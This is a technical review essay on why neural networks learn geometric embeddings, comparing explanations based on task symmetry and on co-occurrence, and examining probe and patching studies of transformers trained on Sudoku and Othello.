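Hwang and Park attribute these shapes to what they call the intrinsic symmetries of each task. For addition, these are commutativity, x + y = y + x, and associativity, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). For distances, the symmetry is that d(a, c) = d(a, b) + d(b, c) if b lies on a shortest path from a to c. For comparisons, it is transitivity, where a < b and b < c imply a < c. Only commutativity is a symmetry in the ordinary sense, a change to the inputs that doesn't change the answer. The others are consistency conditions that link several answers.

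To measure how badly a network violates a symmetry, they compare two probability distributions p and q that ought to agree, using

½ KL(p‖q) + ½ KL(q‖p).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the sum is zero only if the two are identical. For commutativity, p is the network's prediction for x + y and q is its prediction for y + x. For distances, the predictions for d(a, b) and d(b, c) are combined into a distribution for d(a, b) + d(b, c), which is compared with the direct prediction for d(a, c).

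They describe three stages of training. During memorisation, accuracy on the training examples reaches 100%. During symmetry acquisition, the violation falls while the training error is already close to zero, and accuracy on held-out examples rises to 100%. During geometric organisation, the embeddings come to vary along fewer directions (counting only those that explain more than 1% of the variation), and an orderly shape becomes visible.

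In 20 runs of each task, networks whose violation had fallen below a certain level had generally solved the task, and those above it mostly had not. This correlation is weak evidence about causes, because a network that gets every sum right with confidence must give the same answer to x + y and y + x, so its violation will be low however it came to generalise. A low violation is not enough for success either, since a network that always answers 0 satisfies commutativity and associativity perfectly. Commutativity alone could not explain much of the generalisation. When training covers 30% of the pairs, the mirror image of a held-out pair is in the training data only about 30% of the time, so associativity would have to account for most of the rest.

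The measure for comparisons is also stricter than transitivity, which requires only that the order be consistent. Hwang and Park require the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to one person ranking above another) to add up, so that the log-odds for a over b plus those for b over c equal those for a over c. If they do, each person has a score on a line and the network's confidence depends on the difference between two people's scores, which is already close to a geometric arrangement.

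The speed-up experiments give more direct evidence about causes. When Hwang and Park added a penalty to the usual training error for violating the symmetry, the networks reached perfect held-out accuracy in fewer steps on all three kinds of task. Penalties that favour embeddings with few dimensions, but don't involve symmetry, helped less. GrokFast, a method that amplifies slowly changing gradients, sped up some tasks and delayed others.

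But the penalties add extra information. A commutativity penalty on a held-out pair effectively supplies the missing answer when the pair's mirror image is in the training data. Applying the distance condition requires knowing which nodes lie on a shortest path between two others, which the network was supposed to discover. The experiments show that a network learns faster when its training includes the symmetry, but not that a network without such help generalises because it has found the symmetry first.

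### What the propositions prove

Hwang and Park also give three propositions about the shapes. In the first, which concerns modular addition, they suppose that the numbers lie in a one-dimensional, compact space where points can be added commutatively and associatively, with an identity and inverses. If the space is also connected, as the proof assumes, it must be equivalent to a circle, which may wind through many dimensions as a closed helix. But Hwang and Park assume from the start that the space is one-dimensional and closes up on itself, which is most of what makes it a circle. The equivalence also doesn't constrain distances, so a badly dented loop would satisfy it.

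The second proof places the nodes of a path or cycle on a line or circle, with neighbours one unit apart. If the first node of a three-node path is at 0 and the second is at 1, the third must be one unit from the second and, by the distance condition, two units from the first, so it must be at 2. Repeating the argument recovers the whole path. The proof works only because it uses a one-dimensional space and equates the distances in the answers with distances between embeddings. For lattices and the other graphs, Hwang and Park say only that similar structures can be expected.

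The third proposition is weaker still. It states that if each item in a list has a larger number than the one before, the items lie on the line in the right order. Numbers on a line always satisfy transitivity, so the symmetry adds nothing to the assumptions. The proposition also doesn't fix the spacing, so the positions 0, 1 and 100 satisfy it as well as 0, 1 and 2.

The propositions support the claim that if a network's embeddings already have very few dimensions and respect the rules, they must be in the right order. They don't explain why the embeddings have few dimensions, and they don't cover a two-dimensional grid.

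### Weight decay and low rank

Hwang and Park explain the small number of dimensions mainly by weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The gradient restores directions in the embeddings that help reduce the error, while unused directions fade. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the component along an unused direction shrinks by 0.1% at each step and loses 99% of its size after about 4,600 steps. The remaining embedding table has low rank, meaning its rows vary along only a few independent directions.

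Weight decay can't determine what shape the embeddings take within those directions, and Hwang and Park argue that it isn't needed for generalisation either. A network they trained without it on modular addition still reached perfect held-out accuracy, and did so up to a hundred times sooner with the symmetry penalty. But this network was a two-layer perceptron, simpler than the main network, and it had an easier problem because it trained on 80% of the pairs instead of 30%. Its perfect accuracy also isn't evidence that its embeddings formed a neat circle.

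In the grid puzzles, the variation in the embeddings spread over more dimensions as training went on. This is hard to explain if the embeddings only contract in the final stage. It makes more sense if bending the sheet of embeddings helps the output layer, because a bent sheet varies along more directions than a flat one.

### Co-occurrence as the cause

A rival explanation is based on which items appear together. If two labels occur with the same partners, training changes their vectors in similar ways, so the vectors become alike. Those partners have partners of their own, so the similarity can spread to labels that never occur together.

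A path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, shows how local updates can produce a global order. Each node starts with a random number, and each step moves that number a tenth of the way towards each of the numbers of the neighbouring nodes. Any set of starting numbers is a mixture of four patterns, and each step multiplies each pattern by its own fixed factor.

| Pattern | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Factor per step | Left after 20 steps |
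|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 100% |
| Ordered | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.94 | 30% |
| Ends against middle | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1% |
| Zigzag | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.66 | 0.02% |

The constant pattern doesn't distinguish the nodes. Of the other patterns, almost only the ordered one remains. It puts the nodes in a line with 1 and 4 at opposite ends, although no update ever compares those two. The patterns are eigenvectors of the negative graph Laplacian, which are the vectors that the matrix only rescales. This matrix is the graph's adjacency matrix with each node's number of neighbours subtracted on the diagonal. Researchers call a tendency to keep its smoothest eigenvectors a spectral bias.

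*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* attributes the geometry of memorised graphs to such a bias. The paper contrasts two ways to memorise which nodes are joined. In an associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary codes and a separate weight matrix W stores the pairs, so the score for nodes u and v is e(u)ᵀWe(v). In a geometric memory, the score is e(u)·e(v), and the embeddings encode the graph's structure.

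The researchers tested several obvious reasons for a network to prefer the geometric kind, and rejected each:

- *The task demands it.* The global arrangement also appeared when they trained networks only on single edges and never on longer paths.
- *The network has no room for a lookup table.* When they froze the embeddings at random values, small networks with one other trainable layer still memorised every edge.
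- *The lookup table is harder to find.* With wide embeddings, gradient descent found it in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took a hundred or more.
- *The map is shorter to describe.* For sparse graphs it need not be. By the paper's formulas, a cycle of 15 nodes takes about 59 bits as a list of neighbours and 87 bits as positions in a plane.

To see where the arrangement comes from, they studied a network with nothing but an embedding table, which can't hold an ordinary lookup table. Let V be the table, Q the correct probabilities, with an equal share for each neighbour of a node, and P the probabilities that the network currently gives. One training step changes V by

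ΔV = ηCV, where C = (Q − P) + (Q − P)ᵀ

and η is the learning rate. At the start, sufficiently long random vectors are most similar to themselves, so P is close to the identity matrix and the step is close to the averaging rule on the four-node path. The rougher patterns then fade. As the vectors of neighbours become more alike, P changes in such a way that C no longer affects the smoothest patterns, and these remain in the table. In the experiments, this happened even though the embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than there were nodes, and no weight decay.

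The proof is only partial because it assumes that converting scores into probabilities leaves the eigenvectors nearly unchanged, which the researchers observed but did not derive. More importantly, this small network doesn't have both kinds of memory available, so its behaviour doesn't explain why larger networks tend to use the geometric one. The second half of the paper's title refers to this question, which remains open.

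The researchers tested how training settings affect this preference on the 15-node cycle. They measured the margin by which true neighbours outscored other nodes when only the geometric part of a network counted. A network that started with small random embeddings had a margin of 7.87, even without weight decay or dropout. With larger starting embeddings and a lower learning rate, the margin was −0.75 and the network had learned a lookup table. Adding strong weight decay in that second case made the embeddings more geometric.

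In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a setting in which geometric storage does save space. Their transformer memorised random pairings of subjects with attributes from a shared set, such as people with cities, under several relations. A lookup table needs a number of weights proportional to the number of facts, but they prove that embeddings whose dimension grows only logarithmically are enough. Each subject's embedding is a sum of its attributes' vectors, and a small network selects the one for the queried relation. When they gave subjects suitable new embeddings, the same network worked for entirely new pairings with its weights frozen. Saving space may therefore explain geometric storage for some kinds of data, even if it can't for a sparse graph.

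### Symmetry in the statistics

The two explanations overlap when the co-occurrences themselves have a symmetry. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result about simple word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies, these models learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

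M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

A matrix entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict. For months, the entry depends mostly on how many months apart they are. When items form a closed cycle, the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines, so the leading pair places the twelve months on a circle. For items on a line with two ends, such as years, the eigenvectors are also waves, and the items form a curve that bends through several dimensions.

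When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two months, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate dimension. The use of many other words varies with the season, and their co-occurrences with each month are enough to determine its position on the circle.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the result to other kinds of symmetry, including rotations of a sphere. They tested it on the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Transposing all the chords, or inverting them so that major and minor swap, has a fairly small effect on how often they occur together, and the predicted embeddings closely matched the learned ones. The paper distinguishes this from training on a mathematical operation, where the symmetry belongs to the task, whereas in chorales or text about months it is in how often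 items occur together and there is no problem to solve.

### Where the explanations disagree

The embeddings learned from modular addition are hard to explain by co-occurrence. In the full set of sums, every number appears with every other equally often, and each number leads to each answer exactly once, so every entry of the matrix M for such pairs is zero. Two different numbers x and x′ also never give the same answer when added to the same y, so they share no examples that would push their vectors together. Training on 30% of the sums adds only random noise to this pattern. The circle must come from the way three items combine, which pairwise counts can't capture but the algebraic laws of addition describe.

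One of the small graphs in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* consists of two irregular pieces. Neither piece has any symmetry, since relabelling its nodes always changes which ones are connected. The networks learned only the graph's edges, so there was no further rule to discover and no held-out answer to get right, yet the embeddings still reflected the graph's overall shape. Neither symmetry nor the need to generalise can therefore account for every learned geometry.

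In the grid puzzles, both causes could contribute. The translation rule has the symmetries that reduce 28.5 million cases to 72,861, and the edges of the grid affect how often each pair of positions occurs together. Two horizontal neighbours can serve as A and B with 380 choices of C. Two opposite corners can do so with only one, because moving almost any C that far would put D outside the grid. Neighbours would therefore occur together as A and B far more often than distant positions, even if every valid translation were equally likely. The limit on the size of figures probably strengthens the effect.

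Both explanations also allow for a curved surface. On a 20 by 20 grid graph, the two smoothest patterns after the constant are half-waves, X across the columns and Y across the rows, which spread the positions out as a sheet. The next three, XY, 2X² − 1 and 2Y² − 1, bend the sheet. Training also produces about five components, though the match could be a coincidence. The order of the patterns may be more informative. The third pattern, XY, is a saddle, but the output layer needs a cup, and the PCA pictures look more like a cup. This is only weak evidence against a purely spectral origin, because other ways of counting co-occurrences would put the patterns in a different order.

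The predictions differ more clearly when the data separate the rules from the frequencies. If every pair of positions occurred together equally often and the rules stayed the same, pairwise co-occurrence could not explain a grid, but a network that had learned the rules could still form one. If the figures stayed compact but their answers were random, the network would have no rule to learn, and any grid would have to come from co-occurrence.

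## Does a network trained on Sudoku learn the grid as drawn or the grid as the rules define it?

In the grid puzzles of Mojžíšek and colleagues, only four relabellings of the 400 positions preserve every rule, namely rotations of the board by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A mirror image would break the square rule by reversing the fixed order of the corners. With enough solved puzzles, an ideal learner could therefore work out the whole layout except which side is the top.

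The rules of Sudoku allow many more rearrangements of the grid. Three rows that run through the same boxes form a band, and three columns that run through the same boxes form a stack. Reordering the rows within a band keeps a solved grid valid, and so does reordering the bands. Each of the three bands allows 6 orders of its rows, and the bands themselves can be ordered in 6 ways, so the rows have 6⁴ arrangements. The columns also have 6⁴. Transposing the grid, which turns rows into columns, doubles the total to 2 × 6⁸ = 3,359,232.

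If the training data are complete and balanced, so that every puzzle is exactly as common as each of its relabelled versions, they contain no evidence that row 1 is drawn next to row 2 rather than row 3. They do show that these three rows form a band, because the rows share boxes. The digits are also interchangeable, in 9! = 362,880 ways, so a 4 is no closer to a 5 than to a 9. A real training set is only a sample, and a puzzle generator may favour some patterns of clues, so faint traces of the layout could remain.

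### Eight kinds of pairs

Two different cells can be in the same row, in different rows of one band, or in different bands. The same three options apply to their columns, which gives eight classes of pairs. Within a class, some relabelling turns any pair into any other, so balanced data contain nothing that would lead a network to treat them differently. The table sorts the other 80 cells by their relation to (3, 1), the cell in row 3, column 1.

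| | Same column | Another column of the same stack | Another stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same row** | the cell itself | 2 cells, such as (3, 2) | 6 cells, such as (3, 9) |
| **Another row of the same band** | 2 cells, such as (2, 1) | 4 cells, such as (2, 2) | 12 cells, such as (2, 9) |
| **Another band** | 6 cells, such as (9, 1) | 12 cells, such as (4, 2) | 36 cells, such as (9, 9) |

Transposition merges the classes that differ only by exchanging rows and columns, which leaves five.

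Cell (3, 1) touches (4, 2) at a corner but shares no row, column or box with it, while (3, 9) is at the far end of the same row. A network's vectors for (3, 1) should resemble those for (4, 2) more than those for (3, 9) if it represents the grid as drawn, and the reverse if it represents the grid as the rules define it.

### A transformer trained on solving steps

Kniazev and Fijalkow generated their training data with a program that solves puzzles step by step. It first fills every naked single, an empty cell with only one possible digit. When none are left, it looks for hidden singles, digits that have only one possible cell in some row, column or box. If there are none, it guesses a digit in one of the cells with the fewest possibilities, and backs out if the guess leads to a contradiction. The record of each puzzle lists the clues, an end-of-clues marker, and the program's placements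 in order, with markers where it starts or abandons a guess.

Two earlier studies had trained transformers on similar records: *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) and *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025). Kniazev and Fijalkow's network takes its architecture from the second study, with eight layers and a residual stream of 576 numbers. After six passes through 2.7 million puzzles, it completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new ones.

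The program chose at random among equally good moves, so its placements do not follow row order on the page. The paper does not describe the order of the clues. If they came in reading order, clues from neighbouring rows would be close together in the sequence, which would give some evidence of the layout. But training scored the network only on what came after the clues, so it did not directly reward learning their order.

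### Rows, columns and boxes are easier to read than cells

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the residual stream at the marker that ends the clues, when the network has received the whole puzzle but has not yet made a move. They trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and evaluated them on another 1,280.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a given cell | 81 | about 80%, from layer 4 |
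| Whether a digit is possible in a given empty cell | 729 | 100%, in layers 4 to 6 |
| Whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box | 243 | 100%, from the middle layers on |

The two perfect scores are also the stricter ones, because they count a cell or substructure as correct only if the answers for all nine digits are right.

The representation of the substructures stabilizes at layer 4. Probes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 also work on the other three, while probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail on all later layers. Probes trained at the end of the clues make more and more errors as the network fills in the board, but their directions remain informative, since they still rank present digits above absent ones almost perfectly. Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the errors to the probes' fixed thresholds, which suit a board where most digits are still absent from most substructures.

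The success of the substructure probes alone would not show that the network organises the board by substructure. A valid board has each digit at most once in a row, so adding the row's nine correct cell indicators for a digit gives a correct indicator for the row. Any vector from which a linear probe could read every cell would therefore also pass the tests for rows, columns and boxes, but a vector can pass those tests without letting a linear probe read every cell. The perfect substructure scores need explaining because they occur alongside imperfect cell scores.

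The results for possible digits follow from those for substructures. A digit is possible in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. (The paper reverses this condition in one sentence, but its formal definition is correct.) Let R, C and B be 1 if the digit is present in the row, column and box respectively, and 0 otherwise. The digit is possible exactly when R + C + B = 0, and a linear probe can test this by checking whether the sum is below ½.

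### What the network can afford to forget

A solver doesn't need to know which digit is in which filled cell. For example, the clues might include a 5 at (1, 1), a 7 at (1, 4), a 7 at (2, 1) and a 5 at (2, 4). Swapping the 5s and 7s in these four cells doesn't change which digits appear in any row, column or box. Every empty cell therefore has the same possible digits as before, and the rest of the puzzle has the same solution. A network that tracks only which digits each row, column and box contains and which cells are filled cannot distinguish the two boards, but it doesn't need to distinguish them to fill in the empty cells.

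This may also explain why the cell probes level off at 80%. A probe with access only to the substructure information can't always tell which digit is in a filled cell, because the correct digit is present in the cell's row, column and box, but another digit may also appear in all three.

Suppose a puzzle has 25 clues, placed at random on a solved grid, and one of them is in the cell being probed. Another digit is a false match if it also appears among the clues in the cell's row, column and box. For half of the other eight digits, on average, the copy in the box is also in the row or column, so two clues are enough for a false match. The probability that both cells contain clues is (24/80) × (23/79), or 8.7%. The other half need three clues, and the probability that all three are present is 2.5%. The average is 5.6% per digit, or about 0.45 false matches per cell. A probe that picked at random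 among the matching digits would be right about 80% of the time.

This calculation isn't in the paper, and the close agreement may be partly luck, because real puzzles don't have randomly placed clues, the number of clues varies, and a trained probe can combine the evidence better than the calculation does. Still, the result suggests that a score of 80% is possible without any record of what individual cells contain.

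Limited space may be another reason the network leaves out the cell contents. A 576-dimensional space can hold 243 perpendicular directions, one for each combination of a substructure and a digit, but not 729, one for each combination of a cell and a digit. This is only a mild obstacle, because networks can store more features than they have dimensions if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once.

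### Three vectors added together

For each digit, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared 81 probe directions, one per cell, that indicate whether the digit is possible there. In layer 6, the cosine similarity between two cells' directions was about 0.33 if the cells share only a row, a column or a box, about 0.65 if they share a box and also a row or column, and close to zero if they share none of these. The directions might have been unrelated if the network stored 81 separate facts.

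A simple model predicts these numbers. Fix a digit, and suppose that the network has a unit vector for its presence in each row, column and box, all perpendicular to one another. The probe for the cell in row r, column c and box k has to add up three of them, so apart from its sign its direction is

v = R_r + C_c + B_k.

The length of v is √3 because it is the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors. The dot product of two such sums is the number of unit vectors they share, and dividing it by 3, the product of their lengths, gives their cosine similarity. This is 0 for no shared substructures, 1/3 for one and 2/3 for two.

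A network that stored the board cell by cell could produce some of the same numbers. Suppose it represented the digit's presence in each cell with a separate direction, all perpendicular to each other. To test whether the digit is possible at (3, 1), a probe could add up the directions of the 20 cells that a rule links to (3, 1). The similarity of two probes would then be the number of linked cells they share, divided by 20. Two cells that share only a row have the other seven cells of that row in common, so their probes' similarity would be 7/20 = 0.35.

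| What the two cells share | Predicted from three added vectors | Predicted from a cell-by-cell record | Measured in layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box and a row or column | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Only a row or column | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Only a box | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Only a band or stack | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| None of these | 0 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Both models therefore predict the values near 1/3 and 2/3 almost equally well, so those values can't distinguish between them. A better test is two cells that share only a band or a stack, such as (3, 1) and (4, 2). No rule links these two cells to each other, but six other cells are linked to both. Their measured similarity is much closer to the prediction from three added vectors. A probe on a cell-by-cell record could weight the cells differently, but counting a cell twice when two rules link it lowers the prediction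 only to 0.25.

The small positive values for bands and stacks still deviate from the simple model. They might reflect real dependencies, since the digits in one box of a band restrict where the same digits can go in the other two.

These similarities depend very little on how close two cells are in the grid as drawn. Pairs like (3, 1) and (3, 9), which share only a row, have an average similarity of 0.34. Pairs like (3, 1) and (4, 2), which share no row, column or box, average 0.05, although these two cells are much closer on the page. Pairs that share only a row range from neighbours across a box border to cells eight columns apart, yet their similarities have a standard deviation of only 0.017.

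Rows and columns also have nearly the same values in layer 6, as the symmetry under transposition would suggest. In layer 3, however, two cells that share a box and a row have a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.65 for two cells that share a box and a column.

Layer 6 shows the clearest pattern. In layer 4, the standard deviation for pairs that share only a row is 0.076, so distance could have a larger effect there. The paper doesn't test whether any of this variation follows the layout of the page.

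### The same pattern in the output vectors

The evidence so far concerns vectors that the network computes for a particular puzzle, but its fixed weights have a similar structure. To choose a move, the network takes the dot product of its final vector with each token's unembedding vector. These unembedding vectors serve the same purpose as the rows of the table in the grid puzzles.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the similarity of two unembedding vectors depends on whether the placements share a row, column, box or digit. Placements of the same digit in the same row have a similarity of about 0.2 if they share nothing else, and 0.37 if they are also in the same box. Unrelated placements have vectors that are almost exactly perpendicular. Their similarities have a standard deviation of about 0.007, compared with about 0.042 for random vectors in 576 dimensions, so training has arranged even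 these vectors more regularly than chance would.

Once a 5 is in row 1, every other placement of a 5 in that row is illegal. If the vectors for those placements share a component, the network can lower the scores of all of them with a single change to the residual stream.

The pattern doesn't exactly match three equal vectors, because placements that share only a box and a digit have a similarity of just 0.07. It is also consistent with either task symmetry or co-occurrence as the cause of learned geometry. If the training data are balanced, how often placements occur together has all the symmetries of the rules, so both explanations allow the same classes of pairs.

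### Does the network use these directions?

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow patched the residual stream on 300 boards. For each board they took the vector x₁ at the end of the clues and the vector x₂ one step later, after a digit had gone into a cell. They then gave x₁ the components of x₂ along the three directions for that digit in the cell's row, column and box:

x₁′ = x₁ + Σ (w·x₂ − w·x₁) w,

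where the sum is over the three probe directions w, each of length 1. If the network uses these directions as the probes suggest, it should now act as if the digit were already in all three substructures, and should no longer place it in that cell.

Before patching, the correct placement had an average score of 16.8, the highest of any token. Patching at layer 4 lowered that score by about 25, and the network chose a different move in over 99% of cases. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, a drop of 25 makes a token about 70 billion times less likely relative to any token whose score didn't change.

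However, patching also works in layers where this representation should be absent. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared probes across layers and concluded that the representation is absent before layer 4 (the layers in this experiment are numbered 0 to 7). Yet patching layers 0, 1 and 2 lowered the score by 14, 9 and 15, and the network also changed its choice in at least 95% of cases there.

One possible explanation is that the early layers contain the same information in another form, which the probes for those layers partly capture. Another is that the patching transferred the information that this move had just been made, rather than anything about rows, columns or boxes. This could happen if x₂ comes from the new placement's position in the sequence, as the description suggests, because x₂ would then start out as the embedding of that token.

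A third possibility is that any large enough change to the vector disrupts the choice. One could test this by moving the vector equally far in random directions, or along the directions for a different digit or an unrelated row, but the paper reports no such control. Kniazev and Fijalkow point out that the patched network's new choice was a legal move in 73% to 76% of cases in layers 3 and 4, which suggests that patching did not simply scramble the vector. But the figure was nearly as high in layer 0, at 72%, so it is not evidence for the substructure directions in particular.

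Experiments on the network's components have better controls. Each layer has eight attention heads, which carry information between positions in the sequence. In the middle layers, many heads gather information mainly from the clues in one box, band or stack. They lower the scores of digits already present in a substructure there and raise the scores of absent digits.

Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled three of these heads, one at a time, by replacing the head's output with its average over many puzzles. They then measured the network's scores for illegal placements in that head's region and in another comparable region.

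| Layer of the head | Region | Change for illegal placements in the region | Change in the comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| 5 | rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| 6 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Disabling a head weakens the rules in its own region and slightly strengthens them in the other. This is good evidence that the network applies the rules region by region. The effects are much smaller than those of patching, perhaps because several heads cover the same regions. The paper doesn't report whether the network then made illegal moves.

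### The cells come back at the end

The network also represents individual cells, so the conclusion that it represents the board by substructure and "not cell by cell" is too strong if it means that cell information is missing. Probes on the middle layers can detect perfectly whether each cell is filled, provided they don't also have to identify the digit. The network needs this information because it must not place a digit in a filled cell. The unembedding vectors also reflect which cell a digit is placed in, since the vectors for different digits in the same cell have a similarity of about 0.22.

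Individual cells are most prominent in the last step before the output. The final layer has 3,456 neurons that process the vector after attention. Kniazev and Fijalkow searched these for neurons whose activity depends on how many digits are still possible in a particular cell, and found 91 that respond when exactly one digit is left. Every cell has at least one such neuron, and ten cells have two.

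The neuron raises the scores of all nine placements in its cell almost equally, by about 3.0 each per unit of activity, and has almost no effect on other cells. This boost makes the network fill that cell with the digit that the earlier layers already scored highest, which is the right digit in 98.8% of cases.

The test of these neurons had a control on the same board. Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and disabled the neurons of the cell that the network was about to fill. The score of the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the other naked single rose by 0.7. The drop is larger than 3.0 because these neurons are far more active than one unit when they respond. (To count as one of the 91, a neuron had to be at least 3 units more active for one possible digit than for any other number.)

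The network therefore seems to represent the board by row, column and box when working out which digits the rules exclude, and then by cell when selecting where to move. One puzzle fits this account. Its only naked single was an 8 at (2, 6), and pushing the vector along the direction for an 8 in row 2 reduced the probability of that move to almost zero. Most of that probability went to other digits in the same cell, as if the push had changed the choice of digit but not the choice of cell.

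The network may also use the same substructure direction for "this digit is already here" and "do not try this digit next". In another puzzle, it guessed a 5 at (6, 7), ran into a contradiction and abandoned the guess. This returned the board to its earlier state, with a 5 still possible in column 7, but the probe indicated that it was not. After the network tried a 1 in the cell instead, the probe again indicated that a 5 was possible in the column. If this pattern holds more generally, it would be sensible for choosing moves, but the vector would not always represent the board accurately.

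### Other networks that solve Sudoku

All these results come from one architecture trained on one kind of record. The solving program lists all naked singles first, so it is not surprising that the network developed neurons for them. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not test whether the substructures also appear in networks of other sizes or networks trained on other data.

*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) trained a small transformer only on pairs of puzzles and solutions, with no solving steps. For each cell, the network learned to attend to the cells in the same row, column and box. With three or more attention heads, separate heads handled rows, columns and boxes, while with fewer heads these patterns merged. The results concern where the network gets its information, not how it stores it, but they suggest that attention can align with the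 rules without training on solving steps.

Earlier work had shown that a network can solve Sudoku without the drawn layout. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns logical constraints from examples and uses a built-in solver to satisfy them. Its input was a list of true-or-false values that didn't indicate which cells were neighbours. After training on 9,000 puzzles, the network solved 98.3% of new ones, and it did equally well when the researchers scrambled the list in the same way for every puzzle. With the same scrambling, a convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring cells, fell from 15.1% to 0%.

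The design almost guarantees the equal scores, because the solver treats all items of the list alike, just as the grid network treats all rows of its table alike. The experiment's new result is that 9,000 examples are enough for such a network to find the rules without a layout.

In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) gave their network the rules by linking each cell to the 20 others in its row, column or box, and the layout by supplying each cell's row and column numbers. After training, they replaced the vectors for these numbers with zeros. On puzzles with 17 clues, the fewest that a Sudoku with a single solution can have, accuracy was 96.6% before the change and 96.7% after it, so the trained network did not need the positions. However, the links already specified which cells must hold different digits, so the network did not have to discover any geometry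 by itself.

The network in *Metriplector* (Oprisa and Toth, 2026) instead starts with the grid as drawn, linking each cell only to its neighbours on the page, including diagonal ones. One of its layers can sort the cells into up to 16 groups. After training, that layer used nine, one for each box, and the network solved 97.2% of puzzles.

Oprisa and Toth describe this as "zero structural injection", which overstates the result because the network also receives each cell's coordinates and running totals along the rows, columns and diagonals. Its design therefore supplies the layout and much of what it needs to learn the rows and columns. The network did discover the boxes, however. On the page, (3, 3) is as close to (4, 4) as it is to (2, 2), and the network had the same kind of link for both pairs. Only the solved puzzles could show that a box border separates (3, 3) from (4, 4) but not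 from (2, 2).

### The choice of unit

Kniazev and Fijalkow's substructure probes suggest that the network records everything about the filled digits that affects the remaining moves, but in a form that doesn't always determine which cell holds which digit. Their cell probes alone, which scored 80%, would have suggested that the network has an incomplete picture of the board.

Kniazev and Fijalkow caution that an imperfect probe "does not rule out encoding at a different level of abstraction". They probed individual cells first because networks trained on the board game Othello represent the board cell by cell, and because a person looking at a Sudoku sees 81 cells. When a probe fails, the network may lack the information, or the analyst may have picked a unit that the network does not use. The rules of the task are a good place to look for a better unit, since they determine which differences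 between boards matter for the next move.

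## Do networks that predict moves and paths learn a map of the board?

The Othello networks that Kniazev and Fijalkow took as their precedent were given only lists of moves, but they contain a nearly complete record of what is on each square. Researchers have since trained networks in the same way, by having them predict the next item in a sequence, on walks across a grid and paths through mazes.

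In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

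In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Four discs occupy the centre from the start, which leaves 60 squares to play on, each represented by one token with a random starting embedding. One version of the network learned from about 140,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. When the team removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

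### A record of what is on each square

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. In the best layer, linear probes misclassified about 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, misclassified only about 1.7%. The team concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

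In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the second half of this conclusion. They used probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. In the best layer, a linear probe classified about 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when classifying by colour.

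The network predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on which discs are black. "Mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's, so a probe has to apply opposite rules on alternate turns to get from "mine" to "black". A linear probe can't do this because it gives each piece of information a fixed weight.

The linear black/white probe can still find the empty squares. On average, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right 47 + 53/2 = 73.5% of the time. The linear probe was barely more accurate than this.

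Part of any probe's score may also come from information that is easy to get from the list of moves. To measure this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a summary that included who placed each disc but left out every change of colour. These classifiers labelled 81% of squares correctly as mine, theirs or empty. A linear probe on the network's vectors reached 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the classifiers' score and a perfect one. The linear black/white probe reached 74.5%, less than the 80% that classifiers reached for colours using the summary, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks colour changes.

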